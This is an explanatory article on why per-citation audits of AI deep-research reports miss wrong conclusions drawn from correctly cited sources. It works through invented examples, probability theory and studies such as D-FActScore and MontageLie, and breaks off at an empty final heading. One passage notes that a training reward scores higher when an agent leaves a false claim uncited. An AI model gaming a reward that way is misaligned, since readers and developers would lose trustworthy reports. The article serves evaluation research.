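# Errors in combining accurately cited sources, and why citation checks miss them

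## What a citation check tests

Many AI systems now answer questions by searching the web and writing a reply with links to their sources. In this technique, called retrieval grounding, the model works from documents it has just fetched rather than from memory alone. A deep research system does this on a larger scale, running many searches and writing a long report with citations throughout. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer one.

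Citations let readers check a claim. They also let developers measure how often a system's text agrees with its sources, and some research groups use that measurement both to grade systems and to train them. But a report can state several facts correctly, cite each one correctly, and still draw a wrong conclusion from them together. Checking the citations one at a time misses this error because it is in how the report combines the sources.

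### How a report gets its citations

*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent, which is a language model that can call tools. Its search tool sends up to two queries to Google and returns at most three results for each, with a title, an address and a short snippet. Its visit tool opens up to two of those addresses. A second language model then reads each opened page for material relevant to the agent's stated goal and returns an extract and a summary, limited to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) per page. Each page gets a source number. The agent has at most 20 turns and uses the last one to write the report.

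The agent writes from extracts and rarely sees a whole page. If the extracting model leaves out a qualification, such as the year a figure applies to, the agent can only find it by opening the page again.

The agent's instructions require it to cite every nontrivial factual claim. It wraps the claim in a tag containing the source number, or several numbers if the claim rests on several pages. It may cite only pages it has opened, not search snippets. The tag records which pages the agent named, but not how it got from those pages to the sentence.

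Most tagged text consists of cited statements, which report what a source says. Some sentences state a combined conclusion, which is a claim that rests on two or more sources and that no single source states, such as a rate, ranking, trend or cause.

### The audit step by step

A per-citation audit starts by splitting the finished text into statements. The auditor then fetches the source behind each citation and judges whether that source supports the statement, meaning that the statement must be true if the source is accurate. The last step is a count:

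*citation score = supported statements ÷ all statements*

In practice a language model does the judging. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran an audit of this kind in *MedAgent-R1* on answers to 800 medical questions. A program split each answer's evidence summary into sentences and dropped filler such as "Based on the evidence above". For each remaining claim, the researchers looked up the retrieved text behind the citation number and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to answer yes or no to whether the text gave sufficient evidence for the claim and contained every fact and conclusion in it. They report that an agent trained only to get the final answer right failed on 31.8% of its claims. When they withheld credit in training for right answers with unsupported justifications, the failure rate fell to 4.7%, a citation score of 95.3%.

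Two choices in the procedure affect the score, and one is the denominator. Chen and colleagues divide by all substantive claims and count a claim without a citation as a failure because, they argue, it leaves a clinician nothing to check. The same text will score higher in an audit that divides only by cited statements.

The other choice is how finely to split claims. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomCite*, built a checker for answers about a single long document, such as a contract, where each citation names a page. When they split claims into smaller facts and passed a claim only if every piece passed, accuracy dropped by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points because small judging errors added up. The checker wrongly flagged about 10% of true claims with one piece, about 31% of those with two and about 79% of those with three or more. They therefore check each claim whole.

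With that setting, single-citation checking works rather well. The checker gave the right verdict on about 93% of 928 test citations with each of three families of frontier models. It also catches important errors that anyone could find by opening the one cited source. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a report by Google's Gemini on removing alcohol from wine. The report described a machine called a spinning cone column, with operating temperatures for two stages, but cited a study of a different process with no moving parts and other operating conditions.

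### An invented example

In an invented example, a health agency's page reports 12 incidents with a medical device in 2021, and the maker's page reports 3 million users in 2025. An AI-written report gives both figures with their years and cites both pages. It then divides 12 by 3 and concludes that the device, with 4 incidents per million users, is safer than a rival with 8.

In 2021, however, the device had only 0.6 million users, so the rate that year was 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 per million, five times the stated figure. If the rival's figure of 8 per million is correct and soundly sourced, the device is two and a half times as dangerous as its rival, and the report ranks the two in the wrong order.

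Both citations pass. The agency's page does give 12 incidents and the maker's page does give 3 million users. The division is right too. What fails is a premise that the report never wrote down, namely that the user count of 2025 also holds for 2021. Such an unstated premise, without which the conclusion does not follow from the cited statements, is a bridging assumption. (A mismatch of years is only one of several ways in which a combination can go wrong.)

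The text contains three statements to score: the number of incidents, the number of users and the rate. If the rate has no citation and the auditor counts only cited statements, the score is 2 out of 2, or 100%. If uncited statements count as failures, the score is 2 out of 3, or 67%. The lower score doesn't show that the rate is wrong, because a better report that cited a page with the 2021 user count and calculated the correct rate of 20 per million, again without a citation for the rate, would also score 2 out of 3.

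### Rules for a claim that cites several sources

The obvious remedy is for the report to cite both sources for the rate. The result depends on how the auditor treats a claim with more than one source, and the four works above use different methods.

Chen and colleagues aim for answers in which every claim follows from the whole body of retrieved evidence, but their test is narrower. The judge checks each cited source separately and accepts a claim if at least one source is sufficient alone. For the device, the agency's page has no user count and the maker's page has no incidents, so the judge should answer "no" for both and the rate fails. It also fails if it has no citation. The correct rate of 20 fails in the same way.

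This rule is looser in practice for two reasons. First, a numbered source in their system holds everything that one retrieval call returned, up to five passages, so the judge would see both pages together if the same call returned them. Second, the judge accepts some claims that its instructions would reject. In borderline cases, where a claim needed one step of medical inference beyond the text, GPT-5.5 accepted 68% of claims and physicians accepted 82%.

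The checker by Qian and colleagues gives each pair of a claim and a cited page its own verdict, based on that page alone, and counts partial support as an error. It can use neighbouring pages to suggest a better citation, but not to decide the verdict. A later step compares the verdicts across an answer's citations and can flag contradictions among them, but not change them. Their main tests use one citation per claim, so applying the rule to the device example, which has two, extends it a little. If the two web pages were two pages of one file, the false rate would form two pairs, and both would fail. The program's default repair is to delete the claim, and it would delete the correct rate of 20 per million too. If the false rate had no citation, there would be no pair to check, and it would stay in the text.

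A better judge would not fix this problem, because by definition no single source supports a combined conclusion. A judge who sees one source at a time, and correctly assesses whether it supports the claim, must answer "no" to every combined conclusion, true or false. Checks of single citations can therefore reject all combined conclusions or skip them, but they cannot separate those that combine their sources properly from those that do not.

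In a joint check, the verifier receives all the relevant sources at once and judges whether together they support the claim. Zhu and colleagues use one as part of a training reward. Their verifier breaks the claim into its factual propositions, keeping names, numbers, dates and qualifiers intact, and looks for direct support for each proposition anywhere in the cited texts. It gives 2 points for full support, 1 for partial and 0 for none. In their example, the claim is that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million. One source supports the launch and another the funding, so together they score 2.

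That covers facts stated on different pages. A calculated rate is different because no page states it. The instructions exclude a "plausible inference", so read literally they give a score of 0 to both the incorrect rate of 4 per million and the correct rate of 20. But the verifier must also judge factual entailment, and 12 incidents among 0.6 million users in the same year do entail a rate of 20 per million. It is therefore unclear how the verifier should treat simple arithmetic. A verifier that allows it would correctly pass the 20, but would also pass the 4 if it overlooked the dates.

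The scoring creates an incentive to leave a false claim uncited. A claim's final mark is the harmonic mean of its joint support and the share of its sources that support it singly. A claim with full joint support, where only one of two sources is sufficient alone, gets 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. A claim with no joint support gets zero. But the verifier receives only text inside citation tags, so an uncited rate gets no mark. With both citations on the false rate, the three device statements average (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.67. If the rate is uncited, the average rises to 1. The agent's instructions forbid that omission, but this part of the reward does not penalize it. This example does not show whether agents learn to exploit the difference in training.

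Wu and colleagues' benchmark comes closest to what the device example needs. It compares reports from nine research systems and uses a verifier to check selected claims. The verifier may accept joint evidence for a claim, but it must not infer missing premises, and it must preserve dates and denominators. The false rate uses a 2025 denominator for 2021 incidents, so the verifier should find at most partial support for it in the two pages. The correct rate, with a page for the 2021 user count, should pass. The verifier also separately judges whether the claim is true, and for this it may search beyond the cited pages. If it found the 0.6 million figure, its verdict on the false rate would change from unsupported to contradicted.

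This check can still work when a claim has no citation of its own, because all links in the same paragraph count as candidate sources. The verifier can check an uncited "4 per million" against the pages cited for the two figures beside it. If the rate appears alone in a summary at the top of the report, the verifier has no citation to test and must rely on its own search.

| Rule | 4 per million (false), citing both pages | 4 per million, no citation | 20 per million (true), citing both of its pages |
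|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: one source must be sufficient | fails | fails | fails |
| Qian and colleagues: each cited page judged alone | fails twice | no check | fails twice |
| Zhu and colleagues: joint coverage, no inference | 0, read literally | no mark | 0, read literally |
| Wu and colleagues: joint support, no missing premises | partial support at most | open to a check | passes |

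The last row assumes that the check takes place. Wu and colleagues never audit a whole report. The model that grades a report may request one narrow check per grading criterion, and only where the result could change the grade, so the 4 per million goes unchecked unless the model flags it as doubtful. The check also depends on which pages the verifier can open and whether it detects that one gives 2021 and the other 2025. A joint check may therefore catch the error, but it can also miss it even when the verifier has the evidence it needs. When Wu and colleagues looked for mistakes by their own verifier, some of those they found came from mismatched publication years.

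## How true statements combine into a false conclusion

Two hypothetical reports each describe a city's water agency. The first cites a biography to show that Ana Ruiz headed the agency, and meeting minutes to show that the agency approved a new pumping station. It concludes that the agency approved the station under Ruiz. The second report makes the same three statements about another city, where Jon Berg headed the agency. Both approvals date from 2014. Ruiz was in office from 2010 to 2016, but Berg left in 2012, so only the conclusion about Ruiz is true.

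An auditor who checks one citation at a time reaches the same verdicts on both reports. The auditor accepts the statements about the head and the approval in each. As with the medical device, the auditor skips both conclusions if they have no citation and rejects both if they cite two pages.

A per-citation audit scores a report using only these verdicts. The scoring rule might count the passes, require every citation to pass, give more weight to important statements, or even be a model trained to predict errors from the verdicts. The reports on Ruiz and Berg have the same verdicts, so any such rule gives them the same score. The audit therefore either accepts the false conclusion or rejects the true one, even if every verdict is right.

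More detailed verdicts don't change this. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) defines six labels for checking citations in academic papers, including "misreported", "contradicted" and "partially supported". These labels give an auditor more detail about what is wrong with a citation, but each applies to only one citation marker, so the two reports would still get identical labels.

Despite this argument, citation scores may still help predict whether conclusions are correct, though only measurement can show whether they do. A system that misreports its sources may also reason carelessly, in which case low scores would go with wrong conclusions on average.

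The argument also does not apply to a joint check, because a verifier that has both Berg's biography and the minutes can compare 2012 with 2014. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes such a check for multi-agent deep research systems. For each sentence that combines information, a language model collects every passage from the earlier agents' material that at least partly supports the sentence. If the passages together do not fully support it, the check records a hallucination. Citations are tested only after a sentence passes this step, so conclusions without citations are still checked for support.

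The argument also leaves out audits that extract the conclusion itself and test whether it is true. Wu and colleagues' verifier can do this by searching beyond the cited pages. Both methods need the right evidence. If neither page gave the years in office, a joint check could only return "unsupported" for both Ruiz and Berg, and someone would have to find a third page.

### Bridging assumptions that fail

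The report on Berg relied on the unstated premise that he was still in office in 2014. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a way to look for such premises. The paper is about evaluating AI systems, where one study may test a model and another may test an office that uses it, but most of the method also applies to other sources.

He describes each finding by five fields: the object studied, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. Good evidence for each of two findings is not enough to justify chaining them. The end point of one must also match the starting point of the other in all five fields, or separate evidence must show that any difference is harmless. Even when all five match, the assumptions behind the findings must be compatible, and the analyst must account for any data or methods they share.

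The most basic assumption in combining two sources is that they are about the same person or thing. If one page reports that a Dr Lee won a prize and another reports that a different Dr Lee paid a fine for fraud, a report may wrongly say that the prizewinner was fined. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes the same difficulty with gene names, where one gene can have several names and one name can belong to different genes. Product names can also cause this error. As Reynolds points out, a language model, an application built on it and a memo that a lawyer has corrected are three different objects, even if people use one product name for all of them.

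Combining facts from different dates can also produce a false conclusion, as when the report divided the medical device's 2021 incidents by its 2025 users. This can happen without a calculation. Suppose a 2019 article names Norvik as a country's largest salmon producer, and a 2025 article says the largest producer has 30% of the market. Concluding that Norvik has 30% would be wrong if a rival had overtaken it in between. King adds that a paper can describe the evidence of its day accurately and later turn out to be wrong, or its publisher may retract it.

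Mismatched populations or denominators are harder to notice because the numbers look compatible. *No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 40*, a page of archived disputes among Wikipedia editors, includes one about Austro-Hungarian losses in the First World War. An editor had applied one source's percentages of casualties on each front to another source's total deaths and total wounded, and a second editor asked whether this was allowed.

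The calculation assumes that deaths, wounds and all casualties had the same distribution across the fronts. In an invented case with two fronts, the eastern front has 600 casualties, including 100 deaths, and the southern front has 400, including 200 deaths. The east has 60% of the casualties but a third of the deaths. Applying the 60% to the 300 deaths gives 180 for the east, when the true number is 100.

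The outcome can also differ between the sources and the conclusion. In an example by Reynolds, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that searches for its own texts. These findings don't show that the reviewed drafts are nearly always sound. If the application misses a decisive precedent in 20% of requests and the lawyers check only the citations they see, one final memo in five has a serious defect, even though both findings are true.

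Reynolds points to a real parallel in legal research tools, which vendors advertised as free of hallucinations because they worked from trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues later tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and found that both companies' products hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Reports also tend to present one event as the cause of another because the two happened close together. A council's page says the town lowered its speed limit in 2023, and a police page says crashes fell by 30% that year. If the new limit took effect in December, it came too late to explain most of the fall. If it took effect in January, something else may still have caused the fall, such as a bridge closure that kept half the traffic out of town.

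A report may mistakenly treat sources that agree as independent. Ten newspapers that print the same press release provide one piece of evidence, and so do several papers that analyse the same group of patients. King therefore advises against counting such papers separately. AI systems can create the problem themselves. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) calls it "replication laundering" when one AI system makes a claim, another cites it as earlier evidence, and the claim then reappears as a confirmation.

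Finally, most combined conclusions depend on the report having left out nothing relevant, because they are not deductions. In a deduction, omitted facts make no difference. If every member of a committee voted and Kim is a member, then Kim voted, whatever else is true. But when a report concludes that a drug lowers blood pressure because two trials found that it does, a larger third trial that found no effect can overturn the conclusion, even if the report described the first two accurately.

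*Dead Science Walking* discusses this omission on a larger scale, where studies that found no effect are missing from the literature that AI systems search. In the paper's example, someone asks an AI system for ways to improve self-control. Each answer can be defensible given the pages the system retrieved, while the answers as a whole become increasingly misleading. King recommends searching for opposing evidence, but this helps only if someone has published it. He also warns that finding none does not prove that none exists.

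### Chaining two percentages

Suppose 80% of a hospital's night nurses belong to a union, and 80% of the union's members work days. None of the night nurses work days, but a careless reader might conclude from these figures that most of them do, or multiply the figures and put the share at 64%. Both figures can still be correct. If the hospital has 100 night nurses and the union has 400 members, 80 of the members are night nurses, and the other 320, or 80% of the union, can all work days.

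Write A for night nurses, B for union members and C for day workers. P(C|A) is the probability that a randomly chosen A is also a C. It has two parts, one for the As who are B and one for the As who are not:

*P(C|A) = P(C|A,B) × P(B|A) + P(C|A,not B) × P(not B|A)*

The formula requires P(C|A,B), the share of day workers among night nurses in the union, which is 0. The error is that the chain instead uses P(C|B), the share of day workers among all union members, which the source gives as 0.8. With the right values, the result is 0 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0. The two percentages alone are compatible with any value of P(C|A) from 0 to 100%.

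If the substitution is correct, so that 80% of the As who are B are also C, then 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of As are both B and C. The As who are not B add between 0 and 20 percentage points, depending on how many of them are C. The total is therefore between 64% and 84%, so multiplying the two figures gives a minimum, not an estimate. Roche notes in *A condition for transitivity in high probability* that this difficulty doesn't arise if being B guarantees being C. P(C|A) is then at least as high as P(B|A), which here would be 80%.

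Philosophers have also studied a weaker relation, called probabilistic support, in which one fact merely makes another more probable. (This is different from the support that a citation audit looks for.) Probabilistic support doesn't carry over along a chain either. Roche, in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*, gives an example with a card drawn at random from an ordinary deck. Learning that the card is a heart raises the probability that it is red from 1/2 to 1. Learning that it is red raises the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 1/2. But learning that it is a heart lowers the probability that it is a diamond to 0.

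The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proved in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003) that the chain does hold under an extra condition. Let *x* be the evidence, *y* the intermediate fact and *z* the conclusion. The condition is that once one knows whether *y* is true, learning *x* makes no further difference to the probability of *z*:

*P(z|x,y) = P(z|y) and P(z|x,not y) = P(z|not y)*

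Philosophers say in this case that *y* screens off *x* from *z*. The condition makes the substitution legitimate in both parts of the formula for P(*z*|*x*). If one then subtracts P(*z*), the result simplifies to:

*P(z|x) − P(z) = [P(z|y) − P(z)] × [P(y|x) − P(y)] ÷ [1 − P(y)]*

If *x* makes *y* more probable and *y* makes *z* more probable, both brackets in the product are positive, so the left side is positive and *x* makes *z* more probable. The card example violates the condition, because the probability of a diamond is 1/2 among red cards but 0 among red cards that are hearts. Roche shows that a weaker condition is sufficient, namely that learning *x* does not lower the probability of *z* once one knows whether *y* is true.

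Shogenji argues that his condition usually holds when *x* is testimony and *y* is what the witness reports. Once someone knows whether Berg headed the agency, it no longer matters for other questions that a biography said he did. But if the Dalai Lama says in Hindi that he lives in India, his statement is evidence that he speaks Hindi, even for a listener who already knew where he lives. Despite such exceptions, the condition is generally plausible for the step from a page to the fact it reports. It has no such general justification for a step from one fact to another, which is the step a combined conclusion adds.

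The condition can fail even when both sources describe the same cases. Reynolds considers a case in which AI systems draft legal memos and lawyers review every draft. One study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts. The other finds that the lawyers catch 90% of the defective drafts. He supposes that the high-scoring systems mostly fail by omitting a precedent, which is hard to notice, while the low-scoring ones mostly invent citations, which any reviewer catches.

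In an invented example, a high-scoring system produces 10 defective drafts per 100 requests and a low-scoring one produces 40. The lawyers catch 45 of these 50, or 90%. If the catch rate were the same for both systems, 1 defective draft would remain from the high-scoring system and 4 from the low-scoring one. But if all five missed drafts come from the high-scoring system, 5 remain from it and none from the other, which reverses the ranking. An analyst would not find this error by comparing the dates and definitions in the two studies, because they match. The analyst would have to know that the catch rate depends on the system.

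### Counting one survey twice

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much error the assumption of independence introduces. In its simplest form, the rule takes the odds that a claim is true before seeing the evidence and multiplies them by the strength of the evidence. That strength is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

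Suppose a claim has prior odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and a page reports a survey that favours it. Surveys of this kind favour such a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, so the result multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. If a second page reports a separate survey of the same quality with the same result, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%.

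If the second page only repeats the first survey, its factor is 1, because it would report the same favourable result whether the claim is true or false. The probability therefore stays at 50%. A report that treats the pages as independent would give 80%, and both of its citations would be accurate.

The factors can be multiplied only if the surveys are independent in the sense that, once it is known whether the claim is true, the result of one does not help predict the result of the other. Two good surveys of the same question tend to agree because both reflect the truth, and this agreement does not violate the condition. Shared data do violate it, and a shared questionnaire or a shared error in method may as well.

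Two separate surveys can also mislead if they reached the reader through the same filter. *Dead Science Walking* warns that sources may seem to agree when they all lack the same unpublished null results. In a simple example, ten teams each run such a survey independently, only favourable results appear in print, and a search returns two of them. If the claim is true, at least two favourable results are almost certain. If it is false, each team still has a 20% chance of a favourable result, so the chance that at least two teams get one is about 62%. Finding two favourable results therefore multiplies the odds by only 1 ÷ 0.62, or about 1.6, which raises the probability of the claim from 20% to about 29%, not 80%.

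Neither page shows this. To find out that two pages share a survey, an auditor has to trace each page back to its data. According to *Dead Science Walking*, this is possible only where records of origin exist. To find the missing results, the auditor needs a source outside the published pages, such as a register of surveys that teams have started.

### Many premises, each probably true

So far the cited statements have all been true, but in practice each has some chance of being false. The more of them a conclusion needs, the more likely it is that at least one is false. If ten premises each have a 95% probability of being true and their errors are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

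Without independence, the probability that all ten premises are true can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. It cannot be lower than 0.50 because the probability that at least one premise is false cannot exceed the sum of the individual error probabilities, which is 10 × 0.05 = 0.50. The minimum occurs if no two premises are ever false together. The maximum occurs if the premises are always false together, for example because all ten come from one unreliable page. Even then, the ten premises together are only as reliable as the weakest one, and usually they are less reliable.

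High citation scores therefore look less reassuring. Chen and colleagues' best agent scored 95.3%. If its failures were independent, there would be about a 62% chance that ten of its claims were all supported.

The calculation should also include bridging assumptions. If the conclusion needs three of them, each with a probability of 80%, and all errors are independent, the probability that every premise and assumption holds is 0.60 × 0.8³, or about 0.31. Even if all ten cited premises were certain, it would rise only to 0.8³, or about 0.51. The conclusion may be true even when the argument for it fails, so these figures are not the probability that the conclusion is true.

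Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, described a puzzle about belief with the same structure. A writer believes every statement in their new book. But readers and reviewers have found mistakes in the writer's earlier books, so the writer says in the preface that this one surely contains mistakes too. Each of these beliefs seems rational, including the one in the preface. Yet they cannot all be true, because if the preface is right, at least one statement in the book is false.

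Probabilities help explain why the author is reasonable, though Makinson does not use them. If a book contains 300 statements, each with a 99% probability of being true, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error is about 95%. The author can be confident of each statement and nearly as confident that at least one is wrong.

As a tentative solution, Makinson separates the claim that each belief is rational from the claim that the set of beliefs is rational. The example establishes only the first, and the paradox appears when people mistake it for the second. He concedes the unwelcome consequence that the author would have to change some beliefs to have a rational set.

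A per-citation audit gives evidence about each statement separately, which is enough for a reader looking up one fact. But a reader who relies on a conclusion drawn from ten facts needs all ten to be true together, and a high average score is weaker evidence of that than it appears.

### Wikipedia's rule against synthesis

Wikipedia's editors encountered this problem before AI systems began writing research reports. As of April 2024, Wikipedia's no original research policy bars editors from combining a source for A with a source for B to imply a conclusion C that neither source mentions. An editor may write "A and B, therefore, C" only if a reliable source has already published the same argument about the article's topic. The rule also applies to combining different parts of a single source.

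The policy illustrates this with two sentences about the United Nations that both begin with its stated aim of maintaining international peace and security. One continues "but since its creation there have been 160 wars", which implies failure. The other continues "and since its creation there have been only 160 wars", which implies success. Both sentences use the same two facts, so an auditor would give their citations the same verdicts even though the implied judgments contradict each other. The judgment depends on how many wars there would have been without the United Nations, which neither fact establishes.

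The policy's longer example is a dispute between two authors it calls Smith and Jones. Smith accused Jones of plagiarism for copying references from another author's book, and Jones replied that using other people's books to find references is accepted practice. An article may report both statements. But one editor also cited a Harvard writing manual, which requires writers to cite the source they consulted but does not call a breach of this rule plagiarism. This implied that Jones had not committed plagiarism. The editor may well have described the manual accurately, but assumed that its definition of plagiarism was the right one for this dispute, and no source had made that connection.

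The policy makes an exception for routine calculations, such as adding numbers, converting units or working out a person's age. Editors must agree that the result is correct and "a meaningful reflection of the sources". The policy also rules out comparing statistics from sources with different methodologies. These conditions are useful because they exclude some results whose arithmetic is correct, such as the rate for the medical device.

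Read strictly, the rule forbids sound inferences along with unsound ones. If the biography gives Ruiz's term as 2010 to 2016 and the minutes date the approval to 2014, the two pages together show that the agency approved the station under her. The rule still excludes this conclusion unless a source states it, just as it excludes the false one about Berg. Wikipedia's page on combining sources is somewhat less strict. It allows some forms of synthesis, and a compound statement may rest on several sources even if no single source contains all of it. One of its examples is a sentence that combines reactions to the same event in two countries. The general rule doesn't identify which combinations add a new conclusion, so editors have to judge that themselves.

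A strict ban on synthesis is defensible for an encyclopedia, because its editors are often not experts, its policy is to publish no original thought, and it can leave a conclusion out until someone else has published it. But people who commission research usually want conclusions that nobody has published yet. The same ban would have excluded Don Swanson's discoveries, which joined findings from separate medical literatures, and would exclude indirect comparisons of treatments that no trial has tested against each other.

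## Experiments with texts in which every statement is supported

Researchers have tested real scoring methods on texts like the invented report on Berg, in which each statement is supported on its own but the text combines them wrongly. Some of these texts mix up people who share a name, some tell true events in the wrong order, and some present evidence about one drug as evidence about another.

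Two of the experiments test FActScore, a widely used measure that Min and colleagues published in 2023. It uses the same formula as a citation audit but applies it to atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each. A language model splits the text into these facts. A fact passes if any part of a reference source, usually all of Wikipedia, supports it, whether or not the text cites the right page.

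### Biographies that mix up two people

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) built AmbigBio, a collection of 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). For each name, a search program fetched the five 100-word Wikipedia passages that best matched a request for a biography. A language model then had to write the biography from those passages alone and cite them. The passages kept their titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", which could help the model tell the people apart.

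Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat wrote a paragraph saying that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer, and the death year is that of another Dick Hanley, who was involved in American football. A reader would wrongly conclude that the swimmer died at 33 or 34. FActScore gives the paragraph 100%, because each fact is supported by the page of one man or the other.

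The paragraph on John Hemming has the same fault, and its FActScore is also 100%. It starts by describing a historian and explorer, born in 1935, who wrote about the Incas and the peoples of the Amazon. It then gives him the grammar school of a second John Hemming and the Oxford physics degree of a third.

Researchers who study automatic summaries already knew of a related fault, in which a pronoun such as "he" refers to the wrong person. In the biographies, the full name itself is ambiguous, so replacing every pronoun with a name would not help.

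### A score that keeps the people apart

To catch these errors, Chiang and Lee designed a corrected measure, D-FActScore. It starts from the same atomic facts and groups them by the person a reader with no outside knowledge would take them to describe. For each group it finds the Wikipedia page that supports the most facts, and from then on only that page counts as evidence for the group:

*D-FActScore = facts supported by their own group's page ÷ all facts*

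Suppose a biography reads as the life of one man but takes seven facts from a historian's page and three from a politician's. Its FActScore is 10 ÷ 10, or 100%. D-FActScore puts all ten facts in one group and checks them against the historian's page, which gives 7 ÷ 10, or 70%. If the text had made clear that it was describing two men, the facts would form two groups, each checked against its own page, and the D-FActScore would be 100%.

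The real paragraph on Hemming gets 71%. A paragraph on two men named Joseph F. Smith, one a president of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and the other a congressman from Pennsylvania, gets 87% on both measures because it introduces each man separately. D-FActScore can therefore distinguish sound combinations from unsound ones, at least when the question is whether two facts concern the same person. The score still understates the harm, because 71% looks like a passing mark for a text that misleads readers about a historian by giving him someone else's education.

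Three freelance fact-checkers scored 300 of the biographies by hand, 100 from each of three models, with about 21 facts in each.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap in points | People a reader would distinguish | People the facts come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

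D-FActScore accepts less evidence than FActScore, so it will be lower whenever a text mixes people up. The experiment shows how much lower it is and that the two scores can rank models differently. Llama scores about 3 points above Tulu on FActScore but about 5 points below it on D-FActScore, so a developer choosing between them by FActScore would pick the model that mixes people up more. Chiang and Lee found that Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which keeps each fact accurate but does not help a reader tell the people apart.

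The exact sizes of the gaps are less certain. A second fact-checker scored only ten biographies per model. The two fact-checkers agreed on the number of people in at least 90% of cases, but for Llama they agreed on only 74% of the individual facts.

Scoring by hand is slow, so Chiang and Lee also automated the procedure with GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT. On the same Llama biographies, the automated gap was 8.9 points, about half the gap the fact-checkers found. The program counted the people almost as well as the fact-checkers did, so its gap was probably smaller mostly because it accepted facts they had rejected.

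The automatic version made it possible to score all 500 names for five models. ChatGPT had a D-FActScore of 95.2%, and the four open models were between 86.0% and 88.5%. Llama with 70 billion parameters scored less than 1 point above the version with 13 billion. The larger model included more people in each biography but still did not separate them properly. Examples in the prompt that showed how to handle an ambiguous name did not consistently help.

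The experiment is weaker evidence about citation audits than about FActScore. Chiang and Lee also measured citation recall, the share of sentences that have a citation and are fully supported by what they cite. It was only 55% to 73%, depending on the model. They acknowledge that they therefore did not observe biographies that had high citation recall but mixed up different people. Their argument that such biographies would pass a citation audit is sound, but the models of the time cited too poorly to produce them.

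### Newer models and shared names

ChatGPT's lead in 2023 suggests that better models make this mistake less often. Later evidence is only indirect. *Factuality or Fiction?* (2024) tested seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5, on ambiguous questions with several valid answers. Those two always gave at least one valid answer, but all seven did poorly at giving a second. This measures omission rather than mixing, since a model that describes only one of two people does not attribute one person's life to the other.

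The error still occurs. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to build a database of facts and has to decide when two entries are about the same thing. The system correctly merged "MBTA" with the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority. But it also wrongly merged entries for two noblewomen named Eleonora Gonzaga who lived a century apart, and for two pieces of Linux software, one of which stores data for the other. These single examples do not show how often the error happens.

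### True events in the wrong order

A text can also mislead when all its facts concern the right person. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this by changing the order of events. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The false version includes the same events but has Amy go out with John first, so she seems to have provoked the violence.

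The MontageLie test set has 1,303 source texts, each with an accurate summary. About half of the sources are transcripts of television series and half are literary works. The sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, split each summary into a list of events in chronological order. A program shuffled the list, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new text from it, adding one event at a time. At each step, the model was told that the new event happened after everything already in the text.

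The researchers control the difficulty through the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order:

*shuffle degree = reversed pairs ÷ all pairs*

Five events form ten pairs. Swapping two neighbouring events reverses one pair, so the shuffle degree is 0.1. This falls in the hardest of four levels (0.05 to 0.15). At the easiest level (0.8 to 0.9), the story runs almost backwards. Two annotators, one of them an author of the study, checked a sample of 200 false texts. At every level, they found that at least 96% of the texts differed in meaning from the accurate summary and at least 98% kept its events intact.

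Each scoring method then compared the accurate and the false texts with the source. The results below are AUCs, the chance that a method ranks an accurate text above a false one. Guessing would give 50%. AlignScore checks a text sentence by sentence. The whole-text judges are language models that read the source and the complete text and give one score.

| Method | Easiest | Medium | Hard | Hardest | Average |
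|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.85% | 51.06% | 50.24% | 49.65% | 50.45% |
| AlignScore | 56.51% | 56.89% | 56.82% | 56.30% | 56.63% |
| Qwen-3-32B, whole text | 65.80% | 65.80% | 63.13% | 59.24% | 63.49% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.77% | 66.39% | 63.17% | 58.57% | 64.23% |
| DoveScore | 69.06% | 68.27% | 65.80% | 57.87% | 65.25% |

FActScore does no better than guessing, even on stories that run almost backwards, as the argument about Ruiz and Berg predicts for texts that contain the same facts. AlignScore does slightly better. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because it checks whole sentences rather than atomic facts, and a sentence can contain two events and so preserve some of their order.

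The whole-text judges have all the information they need to find the error, but the best of them, with an AUC of 64%, still ranks the false text higher about 36% of the time. In the Qwen 3 family, the average AUC rises with model size, from 51% at 1.7 billion parameters to 63% at 32 billion. Every judge tested is far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so 64% is not an estimate of what a current judge could do.

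### Why checking the order helps so little

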